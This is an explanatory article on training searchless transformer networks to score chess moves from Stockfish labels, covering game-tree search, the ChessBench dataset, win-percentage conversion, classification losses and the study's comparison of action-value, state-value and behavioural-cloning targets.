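# Training a neural network to rank chess moves as a search engine does, without searching at play time

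## How chess engines value moves

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with a score. The strongest engines search by generating positions that could arise over the coming moves, evaluating them, and using the results to choose the current move. Stockfish, a free engine that wins most computer championships, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18. It has to search again for each new position.

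A neural network might learn the results of an engine's searches well enough to play without searching. It can be trained on millions of positions that an engine has already scored, in the hope that it will also score new positions well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a "searchless" engine, which runs no tree search while it plays, can match an engine that does, leaving speed aside. The answer depends on what a search computes.

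### The game tree and minimax

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. If every position has *w* legal moves, there are *w*^*d* positions at a depth of *d* plies. A typical chess position has around thirty legal moves, so four plies give about 810,000 positions. The Stockfish FAQ gives the practical limit of a complete search as eight plies, maybe ten, even for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second.

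Engines use the minimax rule to work back from the far end of the tree to a decision. On each of my turns, I take the continuation that is best for me, and on each of yours, I assume you take the one that is worst for me. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, has a tree small enough to work through by hand. Here are its values, multiplied by ten to read as win percentages for White, who is to move.

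| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Black picks the reply with the lowest value for White, so A is worth 10, B is worth 20 and C is worth 10. White therefore plays B, which makes the position worth 20. C has the highest average over Black's replies (40, against 30 for A and B), but it is still a bad move because one of the three replies refutes it. Chess values are hard to learn largely because a single reply among thirty can determine what a move is worth.

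### Alpha-beta search and the score in centipawns

Most of minimax's work is unnecessary. Alpha-beta search skips much of it and always returns the same value as full minimax. Suppose the program looks at B first and finds that it is worth 20. It then looks at C, where Black's first reply leaves White with 10. C is therefore worth at most 10 and cannot beat B, so the program can skip Black's other two replies. If it also happens to try Black's best answer to A first, it skips two more and finds the right move after evaluating five of the nine final positions. Plaat shows that in the best case, the number of final positions evaluated falls to roughly the square root of the total, so a tree with a million needs only one or two thousand evaluated. This lets the engine look about twice as deep in the same time.

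The best case requires trying the strongest moves first. Engines get close to it by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and using the results of each search to order the moves for the next.

After the cut-off, the search has shown only that C is worth *at most* 10. It gives an exact value for the best move but only upper limits for the rest, so training a network on exact scores for every legal move requires extra searching. Stockfish has a setting for how many moves to report with scores, but its FAQ advises leaving it at one because searching additional lines takes effort away from the best one.

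Since the search cannot reach the end of the game, it stops at some depth, and an evaluation function scores each position there as it stands. For decades this function was a weighted sum of features that programmers chose by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish's raw evaluation was then trustworthy only in quiet positions, so a small extra search first played out any pending captures. Stockfish's scores are very good estimates but not exact, partly because it also cuts branches that merely look unpromising, without proof that they are. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at high depths, and the engine consequently misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find.

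Since 2020 a neural network has supplied Stockfish's evaluation. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on. In supervised learning, the weights start out random. The training program feeds in examples whose correct answers (labels) it already has, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the labels for the first version were evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth. The network was therefore already learning, on a modest scale, to reproduce search results.

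Stockfish reports its score in centipawns, originally hundredths of a pawn. Once it began using the network, the unit was no longer tied to material and its meaning gradually changed. According to a November 2022 change note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), Stockfish had an even chance of winning at a score of 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 by July 2022. The developers then set a fixed scale. In Stockfish 16, the version that Ruoss and colleagues used, 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and a score of zero means an almost certain draw. Other engines have their own scales. Notes from the University at Buffalo describe the S-shaped logistic curve usually used to convert centipawns to expected results. On this curve, an extra pawn changes the expected result a lot in a level game and very little in one that is already won.

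The same curve underlies Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated *D* points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a lead of 200 points means about 76%. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so someone has to fix at least one player's rating to set the others, and the Stockfish FAQ warns that ratings from groups with different reference points are not comparable. Draws also make rating differences smaller. In the FAQ's example, an engine that convincingly beats another, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, is only about 60 points stronger. A 2700 rating among programs can therefore mean a very different playing strength from a 2700 rating among people on a website.

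### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0), the open-source engine built on the same method, search differently. Both use a much larger network with two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. The value head estimates the result of the game from the position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

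The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows its tree one position at a time. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop. Starting at the root, the program follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position it has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position. The program then carries the value back up the path, adding one to the visit count *N* of every position on the way and updating the average value *Q* of everything found below it. At each step down, it follows the move with the largest sum

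*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N*total / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, *N*total is the number of visits to the position the move starts from, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

In an invented example, *c* is 1 and the position has had 100 visits so far. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its sum is about 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.1, only 3 visits and an average value of 0.05, so its sum is 0.30. The next visit goes to B, despite its lower probability and average, because it has had so few visits. If three more visits leave B's average unchanged, its sum drops just below A's, and A is again the better candidate of the two. If one of those visits had raised B's average enough, the search would have kept visiting B.

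When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The average value is a less reliable basis for the choice, since a high average may come from only a few visits. AlphaZero also uses the visit counts in training. It plays against itself with 800 of these loops per move, and the training program adjusts the policy head to better match each move's share of the visits and the value head to better match the final result of the game.

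MCTS averages where alpha-beta takes the maximum and minimum. By the reasoning above, an average should be fooled by a move like C. In practice the visits concentrate on the strongest replies, so the average moves towards the minimax value as the search goes on. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging even helps when a neural network does the evaluating, because its errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error straight up to the root. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games. (This was the Stockfish of 2016, before it had a network.)

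### State-values, action-values and policies

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from reward, describe what both kinds of search produce. The state-value V(*s*) is how good position *s* is for the player to move. The action-value Q(*s*,*a*) is how good move *a* is in that position. Both are win percentages from here on. In the small tree above, the three action-values are 10, 20 and 10, and the state-value is 20. The Q in the MCTS formula is a running estimate of the action-value. A policy is a rule that picks a move in each position or gives each move a probability.

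With best play the two values determine each other:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Q(*s*,*a*), and Q(*s*,*a*) = 100 − V(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the position after the move, with the opponent to play. Now suppose that someone hands you the exact action-values. You play the move with the largest one. By the first equation this move is worth as much as the position was, so you have given nothing away, and the same holds on your next turn and on every turn after it. That is perfect play, and at no point did you have to imagine a future position. All the looking ahead went into the numbers beforehand.

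The position has to include the game history that the draw rules depend on. Without that history, every winning move scores 100, so a player could shuffle between won positions forever.

For endgames, tablebases hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, worked out backwards from positions where the game is over. They also hold a measure of progress, which keeps the winning side from shuffling pieces back and forth without getting closer to a win. These tablebases take up about 17 terabytes, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. Chess as a whole has roughly 10^47 positions, far too many to ever store, so an engine has to approximate the full table with a much smaller function that also gives sensible answers for positions nobody has looked up.

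An approximation only needs to put the top moves in the right order, even if their values are wrong. If the best move is ten points better than any other, an error of two points is harmless. If it is only half a point better, the same error can make the network pick the wrong move. In a sharp position, a move that the network rates half a point below the best may lose a queen.

### Networks built to work with a search

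Stockfish and Leela both contain networks that score positions, but their designers built these networks to work within a search, not to choose moves without one. Stockfish's network is tiny and runs on an ordinary processor in less than a microsecond. After each move, it recomputes only the parts that the move has changed. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) put Stockfish's speed at about 50 million positions a second with the network, down from 100 million without it, and Leela's at 40,000. Stockfish's network doesn't need to be good at tactics, since the search plays the captures out. Leela's search can recover from a wrong first guess by the policy head if the right move is somewhere on its list, because further visits will correct the error. Ruoss and colleagues note that engines tune their value networks for speed in combination with search, and that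 the estimates may not be the best a network could give by itself.

The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained for this purpose are transformers, the design behind today's language models, and so are Leela's recent networks. A transformer treats its input as a series of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. Leela's current design uses one token for each of the board's 64 squares (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Ruoss and colleagues use the characters of a standard text notation for the position, padded to 77 tokens, and add a token for the move when the network has to score one.

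Each layer of a transformer first applies attention, which computes how much weight each token should give to each of the others and mixes in their information in those proportions. Monroe and colleagues show an example in which the token for a white rook's square gives a high weight to the square of a pinned black knight further up the same file. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel. These are called heads, but they are unrelated to the output heads. A small network then processes each token separately, and later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

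The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and about 270 million weights. It applies the same 16 layers to every position, from a dead draw to one with many possible sacrifices, whereas a search engine can keep searching when a position is complicated.

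## Using Stockfish to label positions

Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on ChessBench, a dataset they built from human games on Lichess, a free chess website. They used Stockfish 16 to label the positions.

### Scoring every legal move

Ruoss and colleagues extracted every position from 10 million games played in February 2023 and removed the duplicates, which left about 530 million positions. They ran Stockfish at full strength on each position for 50 milliseconds, with no depth limit, to get its state-value. To get the action-values, they ran it again for every legal move, with another 50 milliseconds per move. They labeled the move with the highest action-value as the position's best move. Finally, they shuffled the records, because the networks learn from single positions rather than whole games.

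| Dataset | One record contains | Records |
|---|---|---|
| State-values | a position and its win percentage | 530,310,443 |
| Best moves | a position and one move | 527,633,465 |
| Action-values | a position, a legal move and its win percentage | 15,316,914,724 |

The second set is half a percent smaller than the first because Ruoss and colleagues dropped the records where Stockfish timed out. In the public data release for Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), the action-values take up 1.1 terabytes and the state-values 36 gigabytes.

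There are about 29 action-values per position, so a typical position took about 1.4 seconds of engine time. The total comes to

15,316,914,724 × 0.05 seconds ≈ 766 million seconds ≈ 8,864 days

or a little over 24 years on one machine. A thousand copies of Stockfish running side by side would need about nine days. The state-values alone would have taken 307 days.

The extra computation of searching each move separately gives a proper estimate for every move, whereas a single alpha-beta search would give only upper limits for all but the best. However, Stockfish then spends 50 milliseconds even on moves that a normal search would soon drop, so it plays somewhat worse than when it has 1.5 seconds for the whole position.

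Scoring every legal move also extends the data one ply beyond the games. The dataset therefore includes values for blunders that players rarely make, such as giving away a queen for nothing. Most legal moves are bad, so the action-values are heavily skewed towards 0%.

### From centipawns to win percentages

Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawns with a formula that Lichess uses when it analyses its users' games:

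win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

For a score of +100, the exponent is −0.368 and its exponential is 0.692, so the result is 100 / 1.692, or 59.1%. As the score rises further, each additional point adds less to this percentage.

| Centipawns | 0 | 100 | 300 | 700 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win percentage | 50.0 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 92.9 | 97.5 |

Under the formula, a drop from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers a player's win probability by 25 percentage points, while a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers it by less than five. Lichess prefers the formula to raw centipawns for this reason. It is also a sensible choice for training a network with limited accuracy, because it gives more weight to errors that are more likely to change the result. The formula is the Elo curve with a different constant, so a lead of 100 centipawns corresponds to the same expected result as a lead of 64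 rating points.

The constant is based on the results of human games. Its developer started with the 87 million Lichess games of June 2022, kept only games of at least eight minutes between players both rated 2300 or higher, and fitted the curve to 75,000 data points (*Lichess Game Analysis Model*, 2022). The "win percentage" is closer to an expected score, with a draw counting as half, because it gives 50% to an exactly equal position, where most games between strong players may well be draws.

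On Stockfish's own scale, +100 means a 50% chance of winning. If nearly all the other games are draws, the expected score is about 75%, well above the label's 59.1%.

The developer also fitted the constant before Stockfish 15.1 introduced the present scale in December 2022. That change lowered the score for an even chance of winning from 167 to 100. The formula converts 167 to 64.9% and 100 to 59.1%, so the ChessBench labels are probably closer to 50% than the human results used to fit the formula would justify.

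The move with the most centipawns also has the highest win percentage, whatever the constant, because win percentage always rises with centipawns. The conversion changes only the spacing between the moves' scores, and therefore how much each error counts in training.

### What the labels lose or distort

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced mate 100%, so a mate in one and a mate in twelve have the same label. Since they also broke ties arbitrarily, the best-move dataset can list the slower mate as the best move. ChessBench has no measure of progress like the one in endgame tablebases, and the networks sometimes play aimlessly when they should be finishing the game.

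FEN, the text notation for a position, leaves out most of the game's history. It includes a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is enough to apply the fifty-move rule. But it doesn't list earlier positions, so it can't show that a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. If White is a queen up and considers a check that would repeat the position a third time, the move is worth 50%, but the network's input doesn't distinguish this case from one where the same check wins easily.

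Stockfish's cache causes a less obvious distortion. The engine stores results for positions it has already searched and reuses them when it reaches the same position by another route, such as by playing the same knight and pawn moves in the opposite order. Ruoss and colleagues did not clear this cache between scoring the different moves in a position. Each search could reuse results from the moves scored before it, so the moves scored first got less accurate values. Ruoss and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect.

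Each label is only an estimate from a short search, which is the main weakness of this method. At a million positions a second, Stockfish searches 50,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, and the Stockfish FAQ describes a million positions as shallow analysis. If a sacrifice gains an advantage only beyond the point where the search stops, its label will be wrong. The labels also come from an older version of the engine. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 is up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17, which came after the version used here.

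A time limit also makes the labels depend on the computer, because a faster chip searches more positions in 50 milliseconds. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, concluded that this prevented them from reproducing the labels, and instead measured how well Stockfish 17 agreed with the existing ones. On 100 test positions, Stockfish 17 chose the labelled best move 61% of the time with a limit of 50 milliseconds, 63% with 1.5 seconds, and 64% when searching to a depth of 30 plies. With so few positions, the differences between these figures are too small to be meaningful, but Stockfish 17 disagreed with the labels more than a third of the time at every setting.

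Mészáros and colleagues also ran Stockfish 17 on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, where one move is clearly better than all others. At 0.05 seconds, it found the first move of the solution in 98.8% of them. Labels probably vary more in ordinary positions because several moves often have nearly equal value, and a tiny change in the scores decides which of them gets the label. A network can therefore miss the labelled move in a third of positions and still play well. Action-values are less affected, since two almost equal moves get almost equal numbers.

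Random errors in the labels do less harm than systematic ones. If Stockfish scores one position a point too high and a similar one a point too low, a network trained on both will tend towards the right value. But if the short search undervalues a whole class of sacrifices, the network will learn to undervalue them too.

### Does a longer search make better labels?

Ruoss and colleagues tested this by having Stockfish label the positions from 1 million games four times, with a different time limit each time. They trained a network with 9 million weights on each set of labels and gave each network the same 1,000 puzzles. Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the network plays the whole solution correctly.

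| Time per move (seconds) | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Agreement with the labelled best move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.1 | 85.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.2 | 84.3 | 62.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.3 | 63.0 |

Labeling positions with ten times as much search did not improve puzzle scores. The network trained on labels from the longest time limit scored lowest, though a spread of two points is about what chance could produce with 1,000 puzzles. Agreement with Stockfish's best move rose slightly, but each network was tested on labels made with its own time limit, so the rise may only mean that longer searches produce more predictable labels.

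I would be wrong to read this as proof that label quality doesn't matter.

At 0.05 seconds per move, Stockfish solves 99.8% of a larger set of 10,000 puzzles, so better labels could improve results on this kind of test very little. Any benefit would be more likely to show in quiet positions, where the differences between moves are small. A network with 270 million weights might also learn finer distinctions that a small one cannot. Ruoss and colleagues did not try this, and chose 0.05 seconds as a compromise between computing time and label quality. Labelling all 10 million games at 0.5 seconds per move would have taken about 243 years of engine time.

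### Removing duplicate positions

How often the network sees each position mattered far more. Every normal game begins from the same position, and a few popular openings account for many of the next moves. If the training program draws positions as often as they occur in real games, it spends much of its time on the same early positions. Removing duplicates leaves 55 million positions from the 1 million games, with the starting position included only once.

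Ruoss and colleagues compared the two ways of sampling positions, again with the 9-million-weight network. When they sampled uniformly from the set without duplicates, the network had a puzzle accuracy of 83.3% and chose the labelled best move 63.0% of the time. When they sampled from the same set at the natural frequencies, these figures fell to 49.9% and 48.2%.

They attribute the gap to the greater variety of positions under uniform sampling, which seems right. But the comparison favours uniform sampling, because the test positions also had no duplicates and puzzles rarely come from the first few moves. The comparison doesn't show whether training on positions at their natural frequencies would produce a network that plays openings better and the rest of the game worse.

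Positions that people seldom reach remain rare under uniform sampling. Mészáros and colleagues searched the best-move dataset for positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions made up only 0.43% of the dataset.

### Test positions and memorisation

For testing, Ruoss and colleagues took 1,000 games from a different month, March 2023, and labelled them in the same way. This gave them 62,829 positions and about 1.8 million action-values. They found that 14.7% of the test positions, about nine per game, also occur in the training set, mostly from very early in the game. They kept these positions because removing them would have made the test set unlike real games.

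The second test set contains the 10,000 Lichess puzzles, with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. Only 1.33% of their starting positions occur in the training data, so solving all 133 of those puzzles from memory would add at most 1.33 percentage points to a network's puzzle accuracy. The puzzles are not completely independent of the labels, because Lichess uses Stockfish's scores and the same win percentages to check that a puzzle has only one winning solution.

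Games quickly reach positions that are not already in the dataset. The first 10,000 games contain about 59 distinct positions per game, and growing the dataset from 1 million to 10 million games still added about 53 new positions per game. Even a huge collection therefore contains few of the next game's positions beyond the opening.

A network could hardly have stored the training set. The largest one has one weight for every 57 action-values, and each action-value appears fewer than three times on average over the full training run. Because duplicate positions were removed, the starting position comes up no more often than any other, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that strong early play comes from memory.

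These counts cover only exact matches. A test position may differ from a training position by one pawn move on the far side of the board. A network that gave both positions the same value would usually be right, but it would be badly wrong whenever that pawn decides whether a sacrifice works.

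## Training the network and choosing a move

A network takes numbers as input, so each ChessBench record has to become a row of numbers before training can start. Take the position after 1. e4 f6, a poor reply by Black, and White's natural move d2–d4. Suppose that Stockfish gave this move +100 centipawns, which the Lichess formula converts to 59.1%. (The position is real, but the score is only for illustration.)

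### Writing the position as tokens

Ruoss and colleagues start from the position's FEN and give every field a fixed length, so that each square or other piece of information always has the same place in the string. Dots stand for empty squares and fill out any field that is too short.

| Field | Characters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Board, square by square | 64 | rnbqkbnr ppppp.pp .....p.. and so on |
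| Side to move | 1 | w |
| Castling rights | 4 | KQkq |
| En passant square | 2 | -. |
| Plies since the last capture or pawn move | 2 | 0. |
| Move number | 3 | 2.. |

These lengths add up to 76, but Ruoss and colleagues give the total as 77. The ply count needs a third character when it reaches 100, and including that character would explain the difference.

Each character becomes one token. The board stays the same way round when it is Black's turn, so a position with White to move and the same position with the colours swapped are different inputs. The network has to learn from examples that they are worth the same to the player whose turn it is.

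The move adds one more token. Engines write a move as its start and end squares, so d2–d4 is d2d4. Ruoss and colleagues listed all 1,968 moves that could be legal, sorted the list and used each move's place in it as its token. (A queen or a knight can travel between 1,792 pairs of squares, and pawn promotions add 176 moves.) The token doesn't identify the piece, so the network has to infer from the board tokens whether d2d4 moves a pawn, a rook or a queen.

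The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers (1,024 in the largest version). It adds a second list that depends on the token's place in the row, because attention by itself ignores order. Training adjusts both lists along with the other weights.

Language models usually have a causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on the tokens after it. They learn by predicting the next word, and without the mask that word would be part of the input. A chess position is complete from the start, so Ruoss and colleagues left the mask out. The token for Black's rook on a8 can therefore draw on the token for White's rook on a1, 56 places later, and on the move at the end of the input.

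The network outputs 128 numbers. Softmax turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. Each result is the probability that the move's win percentage lies in a particular bin, and each bin is 100/128, or about 0.78, percentage points wide.

### Why predict a bin?

Ruoss and colleagues chose classification mainly to stay close to the well-tested way of training language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word. The more obvious method is regression, where the network outputs a single number and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the label.

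*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for classification. On Atari video games, it found that value networks trained with squared error often stopped improving as they were made larger, and sometimes got worse, while networks trained by classification kept improving or at least held steady. Giving a squared-error network the same softmax output didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from the loss (the quantity that training reduces) rather than the shape of the output.

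Part of the explanation may be the size of the correction that each example makes to the network's output. With squared error, the correction is proportional to the error, so a prediction that is 60 points off gets a correction 60 times as large as one that is 1 point off. With classification, the correction to each output is the difference between the network's probability and the target's, which can never be more than 1. Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, argued that these steadier corrections help to explain the good results of the method that ChessBench later adopted.

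The classification loss for one example is the cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for bin *i* and *q*ᵢ is the weight that the target puts on that bin. In the simplest target, called one-hot, the bin containing the label has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0. The label 59.1% falls in the bin from 58.6 to 59.4%, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave this bin. A network that gives all 128 bins the same probability has a loss of log 128, or 4.85.

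Ruoss and colleagues used one-hot targets in the first version of their study. These targets discard differences within a bin, so labels of 58.7% and 59.3% become identical, and the top bin combines forced mates with every score above about +1,300 centipawns. One-hot targets also ignore the order of the bins. Suppose one network puts 90% of its probability on the bin just above the right one, another puts 90% on a bin near 5%, and both spread the rest evenly over the other bins. Both have a one-hot loss of 7.15, even though the first is almost right and the second rates a good move as a blunder.

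### Spreading the label over nearby bins

The current version of the study uses HL-Gauss, the form of Imani and White's histogram loss that has a Gaussian target. Instead of putting all the weight on one bin, it centres a bell curve on the label and gives each bin the share of the curve that lies over it:

*q*ᵢ = [Φ((*u*ᵢ − *y*)/σ) − Φ((*l*ᵢ − *y*)/σ)] / *Z*

Here *y* is the label, *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lower and upper edges of bin *i*, σ is the width of the curve, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of *x*. As in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024), the curve stops at the ends of the range, and *Z* rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

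Farebrother and colleagues recommend setting σ relative to the bin width. Their default is 0.75 bin widths, which spreads a label over about six bins. The 59.1% label gets these weights:

| Bin (%) | 57.0–57.8 | 57.8–58.6 | 58.6–59.4 | 59.4–60.2 | 60.2–60.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (%) | 1.4 | 17.9 | 48.6 | 28.5 | 3.5 |

The label's own bin gets about half the weight. The bin above gets more than the bin below because 59.1 is in the upper part of its bin. The weighted average of the bin centres is 59.1%, so the target preserves the exact label. The two networks compared earlier both had a loss of 7.15. With this target, the loss falls to 5.14 for the one that was almost right and stays the same for the other. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of about 1.2, because the target is spread over several bins.

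Ruoss and colleagues give the width as σ = 0.75/*K* ≈ 0.05, where *K* is the number of bins and win percentages run from 0 to 1. But with 128 bins, 0.75/*K* is about 0.006, and 0.05 would be roughly right for 16 bins. The formula matches Farebrother and colleagues' default, so the decimal is probably a misprint, and the weights above assume 0.006. With a width of 0.05, the label's own bin would get only 6% of the weight, and the curve would stretch from about 44% to 74%.

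The 0.75 rule may not be the best choice for chess. When Farebrother and colleagues varied the number of bins and the amount of smoothing on 13 Atari games, the best σ seemed to stay the same regardless of the number of bins. If so, the right amount of smoothing depends on the values the network is learning rather than on how many bins they are divided into.

Farebrother and colleagues also compared the two kinds of target on ChessBench's 15 billion action-values, using networks of about 9, 137 and 270 million weights. Networks trained on HL-Gauss targets solved more puzzles than those trained on one-hot targets, and the largest nearly matched AlphaZero with its search switched on. They describe the gain as 70%, measured on the gap to Stockfish. In the first version of the ChessBench study, the largest one-hot network solved 93.5% of the puzzles, AlphaZero with search 95.8% and Stockfish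 99.1%. Closing 70% of the gap to Stockfish would have taken the network to 97.4%, well above AlphaZero, so the figure more likely means that the old gap was about 1.7 times the new one.

For the main training runs, Ruoss and colleagues used batches of 4,096 examples and 10 million steps, or 2.67 passes through the action-values. Each run used 128 of Google's TPU chips. For testing, they used a running average of the weights over the latest steps instead of the final weights. In a smaller trial, this raised puzzle accuracy negligibly, from 83.1% to 83.3%.

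### Three targets and three ways to choose

At play time, an ordinary chess program lists the legal moves. The action-value network scores each one, using the position and that move's token as its input. The score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the network's probabilities, and the program plays the move with the highest:

move = argmax over *a* of E[*z* | *s*, *a*]

where *z* is the win percentage and E stands for the expected value. A typical position takes about thirty evaluations, which are independent of each other and can run at the same time. Google DeepMind released the trained networks with a notebook that computes these win percentages for any position, so anyone with the right hardware can inspect them.

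The state-value network has no move token. It learns V(*s*) for the player to move, with the same bins and the same loss. To choose a move, the program makes each legal move on the board, has the network evaluate the resulting position *s*′, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

move = argmin over *a* of E[*z* | *s*′]

This also takes about thirty evaluations, but the program has to generate the next positions, so Ruoss and colleagues don't include this version in their claim to play without search.

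Behavioural cloning trains the network to predict a move rather than a value. The network takes only the position as input and outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves. The loss is −log *P*(*a** | *s*), where *a** is Stockfish's best move in position *s*. To choose a move, the program evaluates the network once and plays the legal move with the highest probability.

The three rules can lead to different moves. This invented example has three legal moves and, to keep the arithmetic short, only five bins. The action-value network gives these probabilities.

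| Move | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 54 |
| Capture | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 57 |
| Sacrifice | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 56 |

The program plays the capture. The sacrifice has the largest single probability in the top bin, but the network also gives it a 40% chance of losing. Chess involves no chance, so the spread measures only the network's uncertainty about whether the sacrifice works. Averaging over that spread makes the program less likely to play moves that might be blunders.

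Now suppose the state-value network gives the opponent 47% after the quiet move, 42% after the capture and 45% after the sacrifice. The program again plays the capture, which is worth 58% to the player making it. The cloned network might give the three moves probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, so the program would play the sacrifice, the move most likely to be Stockfish's first choice. That is reasonable for a network trained to predict Stockfish's choice, but its training contained no information about how much worse a wrong guess would be than Stockfish's move.

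In games played to measure strength, Ruoss and colleagues chose each side's first five moves with a little randomness, rather than always playing the move with the highest Q. This varied the games and kept opponents from winning the same game repeatedly. The probability of each move was proportional to exp(Q/0.005), where Q ranges from 0 to 1. A move one percentage point better than another was about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, and a move five points worse than the best had almost no chance.

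### How much the loss and the bins matter

Ruoss and colleagues tested these design choices on the network with 9 million weights, trained on positions from 1 million games, with one-hot targets and normally 32 bins. Besides puzzle accuracy and agreement with Stockfish's best move, they measured how well the network ranks all the legal moves, using Kendall's tau. For each position, it compares every pair of moves:

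tau = (pairs in the same order as Stockfish − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If Stockfish ranks three moves A, B, C and the network ranks them A, C, B, they agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Variant | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Agreement with the best move (%) | Kendall's tau |
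|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 81.3 | 62.3 | 0.254 |
| Regression | 82.6 | 58.9 | 0.235 |
| 16 bins | 83.0 | 61.4 | 0.248 |
| 32 bins | 83.0 | 63.2 | 0.261 |
| 64 bins | 84.4 | 63.1 | 0.259 |
| 128 bins | 83.8 | 63.4 | 0.262 |
| 256 bins | 83.7 | 63.0 | 0.260 |

The network finds the best move more than 60% of the time, but its tau is only 0.26, which means that, ignoring ties, it puts about 63% of move pairs in the right order. A position with thirty legal moves has 435 pairs. Most of them contain at least one bad move, and many contain two. Whether one losing move is slightly worse than another makes no difference to play, and a search of a fraction of a second may not settle it reliably. Tau is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging one on its own.

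Regression did slightly better on puzzles and clearly worse on the other two measures. The puzzle difference means little because repeating a run could apparently move the score by two points. What appears to be the same default network scored 81.3% here but 83.0% and 83.3% elsewhere in these tests. The 3.4-point difference in agreement is more convincing because it was measured on more than 60,000 positions. Farebrother and colleagues left regression out of their own chess experiment because, they said, one-hot targets had already beaten it, but that is true of only two of the three measures.

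A modest advantage is roughly what their Atari results suggest. In those experiments, classification held up better than squared error when they added random noise to the rewards, but the two did about equally well when they removed the games' own randomness. Chess has no randomness, so the only noise in ChessBench's labels comes from errors in Stockfish's short searches. The labels also stay fixed throughout training, whereas the usual targets in reinforcement learning shift as the network learns.

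Using more than 32 bins makes little difference. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that more bins improve performance, but their figures show an improvement only from 16 to 32. Even 16 bins, each more than six points wide, gave the same puzzle accuracy as 32. Such coarse bins can work because the program uses the expected value. If a move's value is near the edge of a bin, the network tends to divide its probability between the two bins that meet there, so the average falls between them. The program can therefore distinguish moves whose labels fall in the same bin.

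### Comparing the three targets

The choice of target made a much bigger difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network on each of the three targets, using the same 1 million games, and then played the networks against each other for 200 games per pair. They repeated the comparison with exactly 40 million labels for each network. The Elo figures below are relative to the cloned network in the same tournament, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

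| | Action-value | State-value | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from 1 million games | 1.6 billion | 55 million | 55 million |
| Puzzle accuracy (%) | 83.3 | 77.5 | 65.7 |
| Agreement with the best move (%) | 63.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.259 | 0.215 | 0.116 |
| Elo, same games | +492 | +257 | 0 |
| Elo, same number of labels | +252 | +264 | 0 |

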